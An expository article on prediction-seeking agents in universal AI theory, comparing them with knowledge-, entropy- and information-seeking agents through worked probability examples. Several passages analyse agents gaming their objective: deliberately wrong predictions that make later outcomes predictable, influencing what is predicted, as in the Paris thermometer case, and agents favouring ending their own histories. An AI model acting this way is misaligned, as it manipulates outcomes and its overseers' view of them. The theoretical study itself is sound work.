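# Agents rewarded for predicting correctly: definitions, horizons, and influence on what is predicted

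## Agents, histories, horizons and prediction scores

A prediction-seeking agent is an idealised decision-maker whose utility at each step depends on how well its prediction matched what it then observed. The concept comes from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, the mathematical study of agents that start with no knowledge of their environment, learn from experience and choose every action by one fixed formula. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares this agent with three others, which seek reward, a goal and knowledge respectively. Rewarding an agent for correct predictions becomes a problem when the agent can influence what it predicts.

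Betting on a forecast can also give people a reason to influence the outcome. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about its thermometer at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, an online market for bets on future events, used that thermometer to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of April 15 the reading climbed from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, and one trader made more than US$21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 °C, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) describes a similar spike on April 6, which brought another bettor $14,000. Tampering was suspected at that point, but the cause had not been confirmed,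 and neither report names a culprit. Still, anyone who bet on that thermometer could win either by understanding the weather better than the other bettors or by warming the sensor. What will an agent do if it values only accuracy and can do either?

### The agent and its environment

In the theory, the agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns an observation. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors.

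A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action or probabilities for it. An environment is a rule that takes a history and the agent's latest action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Both rules use the whole history, so an action at step 3 may still matter at step 3,000, but an action can never affect earlier observations.

In this model, the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. That is accurate for a chess program. Leike grants that it is often false of real agents, which are part of the world they act on, but he adopts the model anyway because the theory of such agents is still underdeveloped. In the model, a prediction that the agent makes privately and then compares with its next observation doesn't affect the environment, but publishing the prediction is an action, so the environment may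 respond to it.

### From ignorance to a forecast

The agent does not know which environment it faces. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of candidate environments and weights each by how credible it finds it, with the weights adding up to one. To forecast, it uses these weights to average the probabilities that the candidates assign to the next observation. The result is a Bayesian mixture, and the probabilities it assigns to the next observation, for a given history and action, are the agent's predictive distribution. After each observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the observation, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it (Aslanides 2016, *AIXIJS*).

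For example, a predictor might give a weight of one half each to two candidates, a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The predictive probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, which is not the probability of heads for either coin. If heads comes up, the bent coin's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, or about 0.64, and the next forecast of heads rises to 0.76. Tails would cut that weight to 0.17 and the forecast to 0.57. A candidate that gave probability zero to what happened has zero weight from then on, and one that starts with zero weight never gains any, so a careful designer gives every candidate some weight at the start.

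Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction, treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a candidate. Each gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves this weight, so the method strongly favors simpler environments at the start. Hutter (2003) reports in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the resulting forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true source is computable. His agent AIXI substitutes this weighted mixture for the unknown environment and then picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because no program can find K in general, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats this as the main obstacle. Ring and Orseau accept the same limitation in their own agents, reasoning that only an incomputable agent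 can be guaranteed to find the best strategy.

Some of the guarantees for a passive forecaster fail once the forecaster acts. Given enough data, a forecaster that only watches will overcome any bias in its starting weights, as long as no candidate starts at zero. An agent, however, sees only the data its own actions produce. Aslanides cites a theorem by Leike and Hutter that for any computable policy, some "dogmatic" choice of starting weights makes the agent stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that this can happen even when the policy performs poorly in the true environment. Such an agent may predict the results of the policy it follows very well and never learn what other actions would have brought.

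### Utility, horizon and value

To choose between actions, the agent needs a quantity to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, that quantity is reward, a number the agent receives from the environment with each observation. Hutter makes the environment the source of reward because it will include humans, who want to dictate what counts as good.

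A utility function is more general than a reward. It is fixed in the definition of the agent and assigns a number to every history (between 0 and 1, in Ring and Orseau's version). Reward is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward in it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to use utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous one. Part of the motive is safety, because a reward-maximiser would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment whatever rewards they gave. With a utility function, an agent that values correct prediction needs no outside judge, because the function can compare what the agent predicted with what it observed. The history records the observations, and the history and the agent's starting weights together determine what it predicted at each step.

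The last ingredient is the horizon function w(t, k), the weight that an agent at time t gives to utility received at a later time k. Without such weights, the sum of utilities over an endless future might be infinite. Ring and Orseau then define the value of a history h, and of a history followed by an action a, in terms of each other:

```
v(ha) = sum over observations o of  ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)
v(h)  = w(t, k) × u(h)  +  the largest v(ha) over all actions a
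```

Here ρ(o | ha) is the predictive probability of observation o, u is the utility function, and k is the length of h. The time t is the moment of decision and stays fixed throughout the calculation. The first line averages over observations, which the agent cannot choose. The second adds the weighted utility of the present step to the value of the best action the agent can take next. The recursion ends where the weights reach zero, and the agent takes the action with the largest v(ha).

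An example agent has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that shows green or red after each press. Utility is 1 for a history that ends in green and 0 for one that ends in red, and the agent looks two steps ahead. The table gives the probabilities of green.

| First press | Green at step 1 | Lamp then shows | Green at step 2 if it presses A | Green at step 2 if it presses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | green or red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
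| B | 0.4 | green | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | red | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The calculation runs backwards. After a first press of A, the best second press is worth 0.5 in either case. After B it is worth 0.9 if the lamp showed green (press A) and 0.8 if it showed red (press B again). With a weight of 1 on both steps, the first-step values are:

```
v(A) = 0.6 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.10
v(B) = 0.4 × (1 + 0.9) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.8) = 1.24
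```

The agent presses B, although A is more likely to turn the lamp green immediately. If the weight on the second step is halved, the values become 0.85 for A and 0.82 for B, and the agent presses A. Its choice switches at a second-step weight of about 0.59. Only the horizon function has changed, while the environment and the utility function are the same.

Hutter uses chess to argue that agents should look ahead. The reward comes only at the end of a game, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly. He notes that people do maximise only the next reward in sequence prediction, the task of guessing the next symbol in a series. This loses no later reward, because a guess about one symbol doesn't change the symbols that follow. That reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster whose guesses or actions can alter the series.

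### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a forecaster a score based on their stated probabilities and the outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads with true probability q, and the forecaster states a probability p for heads.

Under the hit score, the forecaster names the outcome it thinks more likely and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score is the base-two logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The Brier score is the squared difference between p, the forecast probability of heads, and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, so it is (1 − p)² after heads and p² after tails. Unlike the other two scores, it is a loss, so lower is better.

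A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probabilities is optimal when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and a coin lands heads with probability q = 0.7. An honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty, p = 1, scores 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The hit score is proper, but many dishonest forecasts do as well under it as the honest one. For the same coin, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 both name heads and both average 0.7.

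The logarithmic and Brier scores single out the truth. The expected logarithmic score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is, up to a constant factor, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive for p below q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so the score peaks at the honest forecast. For the Brier score, multiply out the expected loss:

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²  =  q − 2pq + p²
                       =  (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
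```

The first term is a square and is zero only when p = q. The second term does not depend on p. For the coin with q = 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 per toss, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.25. Both arguments hold q fixed while p varies, so they rely on the condition that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

The term (p − q)² is called the divergence, and it is the part of the expected loss that comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. The term q(1 − q) is called the entropy, and it is the part that remains for a perfect forecaster. Entropy usually means a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the products and reversing the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the coin with q = 0.7 has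 0.88, and a two-headed coin has none. This is the expected loss of a perfect forecaster under the logarithmic score, and any further loss is again a divergence, known in information theory as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Brier version of entropy is not in bits, but it is also zero when the outcome is certain and greatest for a fair coin, at 0.25. The expected loss under the hit score can be divided in the same way. A forecaster who names tails on the 0.7 coin is wrong 70% of the time, of which 30 percentage points are unavoidable, because even naming heads is wrong that often, and the other 40 come from choosing the less likely side.

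The agent that cannot tell whether its coin is fair or bent forecasts 0.7. Its expected Brier loss is 0.04 of divergence plus 0.25 of entropy if the coin is fair, and 0.04 plus 0.09 if it is bent. The average over the two cases is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from not knowing which coin it is and 0.17 from the randomness of the tosses. Observing enough tosses will reveal which coin it is and bring the 0.04 down towards zero, but it won't lower the 0.17. Swapping in a two-headed coin removes that randomness, and an agent that knows about the swap can forecast heads with certainty and have no loss.

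## What a prediction-seeking agent is

Ring and Orseau (2011) define a prediction-seeking agent by specifying the utility and horizon of the general agent in the previous section. Its utility is 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It predicts the observation with the highest probability under its prior, updated on the history so far. Ring and Orseau give Solomonoff induction as an example of such a prior. The horizon function gives a weight of 1 to each step up to m steps ahead and 0 to later steps. The agent therefore chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the most correct predictions within that window.

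A prediction-seeking agent has no preference about what it observes, as long as it predicted it. In the example of the two buttons and the lamp, suppose the agent already knows the probabilities in the table. If it presses A first, it predicts green with a 0.6 chance of being right, but its second prediction has only a 0.5 chance. If it presses B first, it predicts red, also with a 0.6 chance. If the lamp then shows green, it presses A next and predicts green, with a 0.9 chance of being right. If the lamp shows red, it presses B again and predicts green, with a 0.8 chance.

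```
v(A) = 0.6 + 0.5                        = 1.10
v(B) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8      = 1.44
```

The prediction-seeking agent presses B. The agent that valued green also pressed B, but it switched to A when the second step counted for half as much. The prediction-seeking agent doesn't switch, because both first presses give it the same chance of a correct first prediction. Rewiring the lamp to swap its two colours throughout would change the green-valuing agent's calculation but not the prediction-seeking agent's.

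### Which observation and which action

The definition has a problem with its indices. Utility should be a function of the history h, but the next observation is not yet part of h. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wrote the definition out with explicit time steps, which made the problem visible. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, then moved everything back by one step:

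```
2012:  u(h) = 1  if  o(|h|+1) is the o with the largest ρ(o | ha),
                 where a is the agent's action after h
2015:  u(h) = 1  if  o(t) is the o with the largest ρ(o | h(t−1) a(t)),
                 where h = a(1) o(1) ... a(t) o(t)
```

Here |h| is the length of h, and h(t−1) is the history without its last action and observation. In the 2012 version, the utility of a history depends on an action and observation that come after it. In the 2015 version, it depends on the history's last action and observation, so the history and the prior together determine its utility.

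The difference affects what the agent does. The agent compares actions by their values v(ha), which include only the utilities of histories longer than h. Under the 2012 indexing, the score for the next observation belongs to u(h), which is the same for every action and so does not affect the comparison. An agent built exactly to that formula would ignore how predictable the immediate result of its action was. The 2015 version is consistent with the recursion, and the lamp calculation above uses it.

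At each step, the agent chooses an action, predicts the result, and then observes it. Ring and Orseau define the prediction as the most probable observation given the history h, but their histories end in an action in one place and in an observation in another. If h ended in an observation, the agent would have to predict before choosing its action, and its prior gives probabilities for observations only for a given action. Both of Hibbard's versions condition the prediction on the action.

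### Predictions made by a rule or chosen as actions

In Ring and Orseau's agent, a fixed rule produces the prediction, so the agent can raise its score only through its actions, such as pressing a different button. When Hutter applies AIXI to sequence prediction, the prediction itself is the action. The agent outputs a bit, and the environment returns a reward of 1 if the bit matches the next one in the sequence and 0 otherwise.

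If the agent knows the true probabilities and its outputs do not affect the sequence, the two designs behave identically. Hutter shows that the agent outputs the more probable bit at every step, whatever its horizon, and faces no trade-off between exploring and collecting reward. Its expected reward over m steps is m minus the expected number of errors, the highest any predictor can achieve.

If the agent has to learn, the known guarantees are very different. Suppose the sequence is deterministic and the shortest program for it is K bits long. The fixed rule then makes at most about K errors. At each error, the actual observation was no more probable than the predicted one, so its probability was at most 1/2. The candidate programs that survive the error therefore held at most half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with weight 2^−K and never loses any, so the remaining weight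 can halve only about K times.

Hutter proves only that the agent that chooses its predictions makes at most a constant times 2 to the power K errors, and only if it looks one step ahead. With K = 20, that is about a million errors instead of 20, before multiplying by the constant. The bound is weaker because the agent has to learn from its rewards what the task is. It also considers environments that would have withheld the reward for either bit, so a failed guess of 0 doesn't establish that 1 would have succeeded, and one error may eliminate only a single program. Hutter suspects that the bound is loose and that the true number of errors is also proportional to K. He has "only weak arguments" for this, but he couldn't construct a sequence on which the agent did worse.

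All of this assumes that the sequence takes no notice of the predictions. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, makes that part of the meaning of the word: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." Without the assumption, the two designs come apart even for an agent that knows everything about its environment. Suppose a machine tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. If the agent's first prediction is wrong, the machine uses a two-headed coin for the next ten tosses. If it is right, the machine keeps the old coin. The agent predicts heads on all ten later tosses in either case, so the expected numbers of correct predictions are:

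```
first prediction heads:  0.7 + 10 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1) = 8.6
first prediction tails:  0.3 + 10 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1) = 9.4
```

An agent that chooses its predictions will say tails, expecting to be wrong, because a mistake now lets it predict the next ten tosses with certainty. The fixed-rule agent says heads because heads is more likely. It would exploit the machine only if it could bring out the two-headed coin through some other action.

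### Planning with the prior or with the true environment

A fixed-rule agent needs probabilities both to average over future observations when it plans and to make its predictions. The learning agent described so far uses one prior for both. Ring and Orseau also define a non-learning variant, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment but still predicts with the prior.

The agent knows the environment but predicts without that knowledge, because otherwise the definition would not tell it what to do. In the paper's model, the true environment is a single program that returns a definite observation for any series of actions. An agent that used this program to predict would be right at every step, whatever it did, so all its actions would have the same value.

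In effect, the variant has an omniscient planner choose actions to help an ignorant predictor. For example, button A might run a lamp through a fixed but complicated sequence of a thousand colours, while button B keeps it green. The planner knows the whole sequence in advance and which colours the predictor would get wrong, so it may well press B a thousand times to avoid those errors.

When the agent uses one prior for both purposes, it judges its future accuracy by the same beliefs it uses to make predictions. It therefore expects to be right with the probability it assigns to the outcome it considers most likely. The agent that gave equal weight to a fair coin and a bent one expects to be right 70% of the time by naming heads. If the coin is fair, it will be right 50% of the time, which is the rate the non-learning variant would have planned for.

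Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent's behaviour to converge to that of the non-learning agent, but they offer no proof. The dogmatic priors discussed in the previous section are a reason for caution about this expectation.

### Hits and logarithms

Ring and Orseau's utility is the hit score. A designer could instead use the logarithmic score and have the agent report a probability for every possible outcome, which would change the situations it prefers. Suppose one action leads to two possible outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to ten, one with probability 0.55 and nine with 0.05 each. An agent that knows these probabilities and maximizes the hit score prefers the second action, because its best guess will be right 55% of the time rather than 50%. With the logarithmic score it prefers the first, because the outcome is less uncertain overall (1 bit of entropy, compared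 with about 2.4).

| Score per step, for an honest forecast | Two outcomes at 0.5 | One at 0.55, nine at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hits (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | −1.00 | −2.42 |
| Expected Brier loss, summed over outcomes (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.675 |

The hit score is higher for the second action because it depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. The logarithmic score is higher for the first. Under the second action, the forecaster is wrong 45% of the time, and each time it gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.05, for a penalty of 4.3 bits. The expected logarithmic score is the negative of the entropy, which is 1 bit for the first action and about 2.42 bits for the second. The first action also has the lower Brier loss.

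When each step has only two possible outcomes, the scores always rank single steps the same way, because entropy falls steadily as the probability of the more likely outcome rises from 0.5 to 1. But they can rank series of steps differently. Two steps with top probabilities of 0.75 and 0.75 give 1.5 expected hits, and two steps with 0.5 and 0.98 give 1.48, so an agent that counts hits chooses the first pair. The pairs' total entropies are 1.62 and 1.14 bits, so an agent with the logarithmic score chooses the second pair, even though one of its steps is completely unpredictable.

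The scores also differ in how much they reward learning. An agent scored on hits gains nothing from information that leaves its best guess unchanged, but that information can still improve its expected logarithmic score. For example, the agent that can't tell the fair coin from the bent one names heads. If it learned which coin it had, it could still do no better than name heads, and its expected hit rate would stay at 0.7. Its expected logarithmic loss would fall from 0.88 bits per toss to 0.73, the average of the two coins' entropies.

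### Minimising the entropy of one's own observations

With the logarithmic score, the fixed-rule agent has a simple description: it minimises the expected entropy of its own future observations. Suppose it has history h and considers action a. If it then observes o, its score is log ρ(o | ha). Since it uses the same ρ to plan, it expects to observe o with probability ρ(o | ha), and its expected score for the step is

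```
sum over observations o of  ρ(o | ha) × log ρ(o | ha)  =  −H(ha)
```

where H(ha) is the entropy of the predictive distribution. The same holds at every later step, for every history the agent might then have. Putting these scores into the value recursion gives

```
v(ha) = −w × H(ha)  +  the expected value of the best actions afterwards
```

with w the weight on that step. The value of a whole plan is therefore minus the weighted sum of the entropies the agent expects to meet, and maximising the one means minimising the other.

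If all steps within the horizon have equal weight, the sum is the entropy of the whole series of observations, because the entropy of a series equals the entropy of its first member plus the expected entropy of each later one given those before it. For the lamp, pressing A first gives an entropy of 0.97 bits at step 1 and 1 bit at step 2, or 1.97 in all. Pressing B first also gives 0.97 bits at step 1, but only 0.62 at step 2, or 1.59 in all. Computing the entropy directly from the probabilities of the four possible pairs of colours gives the same totals.

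This entropy reflects the agent's uncertainty as well as randomness in the world. For the unknown coin, 0.15 of the 0.88 bits come from not knowing which coin it is, and the utility function rewards the agent equally for removing that ignorance and for reducing the randomness. The non-learning variant's expected loss at each step separates the two, because it is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the divergence of the forecast from them. If this variant assigns zero probability to something that can happen, its expected loss is infinite. A learning agent that does the same doesn't expect such a loss, because it considers the event impossible.

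Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained practical agents on a closely related objective in *SMiRL*. An agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of its new state under a model fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode. They show that the sum of the states' entropies is at most the expected logarithmic loss, and that the two are equal if the model is accurate. The gap is again the divergence.

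However, their basic model predicts the next state from how often each state has occurred and ignores the order. An agent that alternates strictly between two states loses 1 bit per step under this model, while a forecaster that uses the full history soon learns the pattern and then loses nothing. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, draw the same distinction with a similar two-state example. A SMiRL-style surprise-minimising agent would therefore avoid some variety that a prediction-seeking agent would accept.

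A prediction-seeking agent also predicts after choosing its action, so it need not be predictable to anyone else. Jarne Ornia and colleagues want robots that people and other machines can predict, so they penalise the long-run entropy of the robot's behaviour. They compare the entropy of the next state given only the current state with its entropy given the action as well. The two are equal if the robot's policy is deterministic, but the first can be larger if the robot acts at random. In a fully deterministic world, a prediction-seeking agent could choose its actions by rolling dice and still predict every result, while an onlooker who couldn't see the dice would often be wrong.

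The logarithmic score can also give an agent a reason to end its own history. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture output a few observations and then stop, so the predictive probabilities can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance of what comes next. If it is interpreted as a chance of death, a designer has to assign a utility to histories that stop. Suppose the steps that never happen count as zero. An agent rewarded for each correct prediction then loses by stopping, because further steps could only have added to its total. But an agent with the logarithmic score gains by stopping, because every score is zero or negative and uncertain observations would lower its total. The paper cites earlier work by Martin and colleagues on suicidal behaviour in agents whose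 rewards are all negative.

Adding a constant to each step's score fixes this. If there are N possible observations, log N is enough, because entropy is never greater than log N, so the expected score of an honest forecast is never negative. The constant does not affect choices between histories of equal length.

### When the definition becomes circular

A prediction-seeking agent's utility depends on what the agent believed as well as what happened, whereas many utility functions depend only on what happened. Two agents with identical histories but different priors can receive different utilities if only one predicted the last observation. The utility of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also depends on its beliefs, but the utilities of their reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents do not.

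The definition refers to the agent's own beliefs, but it is not circular as long as each prediction depends only on the prior, the history and the chosen action, which are all fixed before the observation arrives. Anyone who knows the prior can then go through a history step by step and calculate every utility. The agent can do the same for possible future histories, because each one determines what the agent would believe.

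Berseth and colleagues faced the same dependence in practice. Their model changes after every step, so the same state can bring a different reward each time. They therefore add the model's parameters and the number of steps to the state the agent sees. The reward is then an ordinary function of this larger state, which standard learning algorithms can handle. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't need this addition because its history already contains everything that determines the reward.

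The definition becomes circular when the next observation depends on the prediction and the agent's forecast has to allow for that. Its candidate environments then need to know the prediction before they can supply the probabilities from which the agent is supposed to calculate it:

```
ρ(o | ha)  =  sum over environments of  weight × probability of o,
              given h, a and the agent's own forecast ρ( · | ha)
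```

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, the correct forecast depends on which forecast is made. A forecast that stays correct after its own effect is called a fixed point, and there may be none, one or several. Suppose a fixed rule tells an agent to predict the more probable of two colours that a lamp can show. If the lamp always shows the colour the agent didn't predict, no prediction satisfies the rule, because predicting a colour makes it impossible. If the lamp always shows the predicted colour, both predictions satisfy the rule, and it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

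An environment can respond to an agent's predictions even if the agent doesn't announce them. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the companion to their paper on delusion, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's description. An environment with the agent's code and history could work out what the agent will predict. No computable environment could keep falsifying the predictions of an ideal Solomonoff predictor, which makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. But a second computer with a copy of the code and enough speed could do this to a program running on a real computer.

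The agent can avoid the circle by ignoring its influence and predicting from the past as if its predictions did not affect the lamp. Its predictions are then well defined, but the contrary lamp makes every one of them wrong. The circle also disappears if the prediction is treated as an action. The agent then works out what would follow each possible prediction and compares the expected scores, as it does for button presses. With the contrary lamp, both predictions have an expected score of 0. Another lamp might show green with probability 0.9 if the agent predicts green, and red with probability 0.6 if it predicts red. Whichever colour the agent predicts becomes the more probable one, but the agent predicts green because that prediction is more likely to come true.

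## How it differs from agents that seek knowledge or preferred observations

A prediction-seeking agent gains nothing from an observation that proves its prediction wrong. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which they call "in many ways the opposite" of the prediction-seeking agent, looks for such observations because they eliminate possible environments. Their candidate environments are deterministic programs, so every observation either fits a program or rules it out. If ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the programs that fit history h, the agent's utility is −ρ(h), which rises whenever a program is ruled out.

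The knowledge-seeking agent counts only the last of the next m steps, rather than all of them, so it doesn't matter when the agent learns something as long as it knows as much as possible by that step.

At the start, the knowledge-seeking agent assigns probability ρ(h) to ending up with history h. The expected utility of a plan is therefore minus the sum of ρ(h)² over the histories the plan might produce. A plan with only one possible history is worth −1, and a plan with ten equally likely histories is worth −0.1. Adding 1 to these values gives the Brier version of entropy, summed over outcomes. If both agents look one step ahead and the prediction-seeking agent uses the Brier score, it minimises the same quantity that the knowledge-seeking agent maximises.

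Ring and Orseau briefly introduce a surprise-seeking agent to support an argument about the knowledge-seeking one. The surprise-seeking agent's utility is 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction, which is the exact opposite of the hit score. In the example of the two buttons and the lamp, the prediction-seeking agent presses B, but the surprise-seeking agent presses A because the expected number of errors over two steps is 0.9 with A and at most 0.66 with B.

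Seeking surprise differs slightly from seeking knowledge. In the earlier example, one action has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and the other has one outcome with probability 0.55 and nine with probability 0.05 each. The surprise-seeking agent takes the first action because it will be wrong 50% of the time rather than 45%. The knowledge-seeking agent, looking one step ahead, takes the second because that action's expected utility is −0.325 rather than −0.5. It will be wrong less often, but an unlikely outcome would eliminate 95% of the remaining weight.

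### Seeking entropy

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents the knowledge-seeking agent as a model of intelligence in its own right. The agent needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely, whereas AIXI needs a teacher to set its tasks by supplying rewards. Aslanides credits Orseau with two versions of the agent's utility: minus the probability of the latest observation, and minus the logarithm of that probability. They differ most for rare events. Cutting an observation's probability from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.009 to the first utility but 3.3 bits to the second.

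Leike calls the agent with logarithmic utility "entropy-seeking" because its expected utility is the entropy of its future observations. The prediction-seeking agent with the logarithmic score minimises the same entropy, so if the two agents have the same horizon and prior, they rank all plans in opposite orders.

The published definitions differ in a way that matters over several steps. Aslanides scores each observation by its probability given the history before it, while *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the probability of the whole history. If utility counts at every step, the second definition counts the first observation again at each later step, and so favours early surprises. If utility counts only on one final date, the logarithm of the whole history's probability is the sum of the logarithms for each step, so each observation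 counts once.

An entropy-seeking agent can also choose an uninformative action if its probabilities add up to less than 1, as they do when some candidate programs stop. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an example in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* with two equally credible environments. After action A, one environment returns 0 with probability 0.1 and the other returns 1 with probability 0.1; otherwise, they end. After action B, both return 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. The agent can tell the environments apart only by taking A. But the entropy formula gives 0.43 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent chooses B and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects this, because A then has an entropy of 1 bit and B has an entropy of 0.

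### Information and noise

The entropy of the agent's next observation reflects both its ignorance of the environment and the environment's own randomness. To separate the two, suppose that candidate environment ν is the true one. The agent forecasts with its mixture ρ, so its expected logarithmic loss is the entropy of ν plus the divergence of ρ from ν. Averaging this over the candidates, with the agent's weights w(ν), gives the loss the agent itself expects, which is the entropy of ρ:

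```
H(ρ)  =  sum over ν of  w(ν) × H(ν)        (noise)
       + sum over ν of  w(ν) × D(ν, ρ)     (expected information)
```

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first line is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew its environment. The second line is the information the agent expects to gain about its environment. By Bayes' rule, observation o multiplies the weight of ν by ν(o)/ρ(o), so a candidate gains weight when it predicted o better than the mixture did. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor if ν is true. Aslanides shows that averaging the divergence over all candidates gives the expected fall in the entropy of the weights.

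For the agent unsure whether its coin is fair or bent, 0.15 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next flip are information about which coin it has. The same figure can be calculated from the weights the agent gives the two possibilities. Their entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.94 after heads or 0.65 after tails. Heads has probability 0.7, so the expected fall is 0.15 bits.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an information-seeking agent that seeks only this second part. The agent's utility is the fall in the entropy of its weights. The expected utility is never negative, but the utility of a particular observation can be. If the agent already gives the bent coin a weight of 0.9, tails lowers that weight to 0.64 and raises the entropy of the weights from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. The agent's utility for that toss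 is −0.47, even though the toss gave it useful evidence.

The prediction-seeking agent with the logarithmic score tries to avoid both noise and information. An observation can teach the agent something only if the agent was unsure what it would observe, and that uncertainty lowers its expected score. The entropy-seeking agent seeks both noise and information, while the information-seeking agent is indifferent to noise.

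These agents differ in how they choose among three options, each lasting two steps. In the first, a coin that the agent knows to be fair is tossed twice. In the second, the agent sees an unknown bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then sees the same bit again. In the third, the agent sees a blank screen at both steps.

| Option | Entropy (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information (bits) | Expected correct predictions |
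|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, tossed twice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown bit, shown twice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Blank screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The prediction-seeking agent ranks the blank screen first, then the bit, then the coin, whether it uses the logarithmic or the hit score. The entropy-seeking and surprise-seeking agents rank them in the reverse order. The information-seeking agent ranks the bit first and is indifferent between the other two.

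An entropy-seeking agent can stop exploring if it finds a source of noise with enough equally likely outcomes, such as an untuned television. Each new image is so improbable that nothing else in the agent's world offers as much reward. When Aslanides tested this in a simulated grid world, the entropy-seeking agents got "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. Leike and Hutter report that in deterministic environments, which have no noise, both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally by their own standards.

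Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. A prediction-seeking agent facing the blank screen has no reason to look elsewhere, since it would lose some accuracy by learning anything new.

However, the division between noise and information depends on which candidates the agent considers. Suppose its list replaces the fair coin with four deterministic programs, one for each possible sequence of two tosses, with a weight of 1/4 each. The forecasts are the same as before at every step. But each toss now eliminates half of the remaining programs, so all 2 bits count as information, and the information-seeking agent prefers the coin to the bit. The other agents' rankings don't change, because they depend only on the forecasts.

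This ambiguity affects the Solomonoff prior too. Leike and Hutter note that one can write it as a weighted sum over programs or as a mixture of probabilistic environments. In the sum over programs, a random sequence is one of many possible fixed sequences, while in the mixture it can be noise from a known source. A designer therefore needs to specify only the forecasts for a prediction-seeking agent, but an information-seeking agent also needs a list of hypotheses to distinguish.

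### Rewarding better predictions

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another kind of curiosity, in which an agent's reward is the improvement in its predictions. He often describes this improvement as progress in compression, because a better predictor can encode the same data in fewer bits. One way to calculate the reward is to score the predictor on the latest observation before and after learning, and take the difference.

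This reward ranks the three options the same way information-seeking does. It is zero for the fair coin, because the predictor learns nothing from it, and zero for the blank screen, because the predictions cannot improve. For the unknown bit, the loss is 1 bit under the old predictor and zero under the updated one, so the reward is 1 bit. At the second step the predictor is already perfect, so it gets no further reward.

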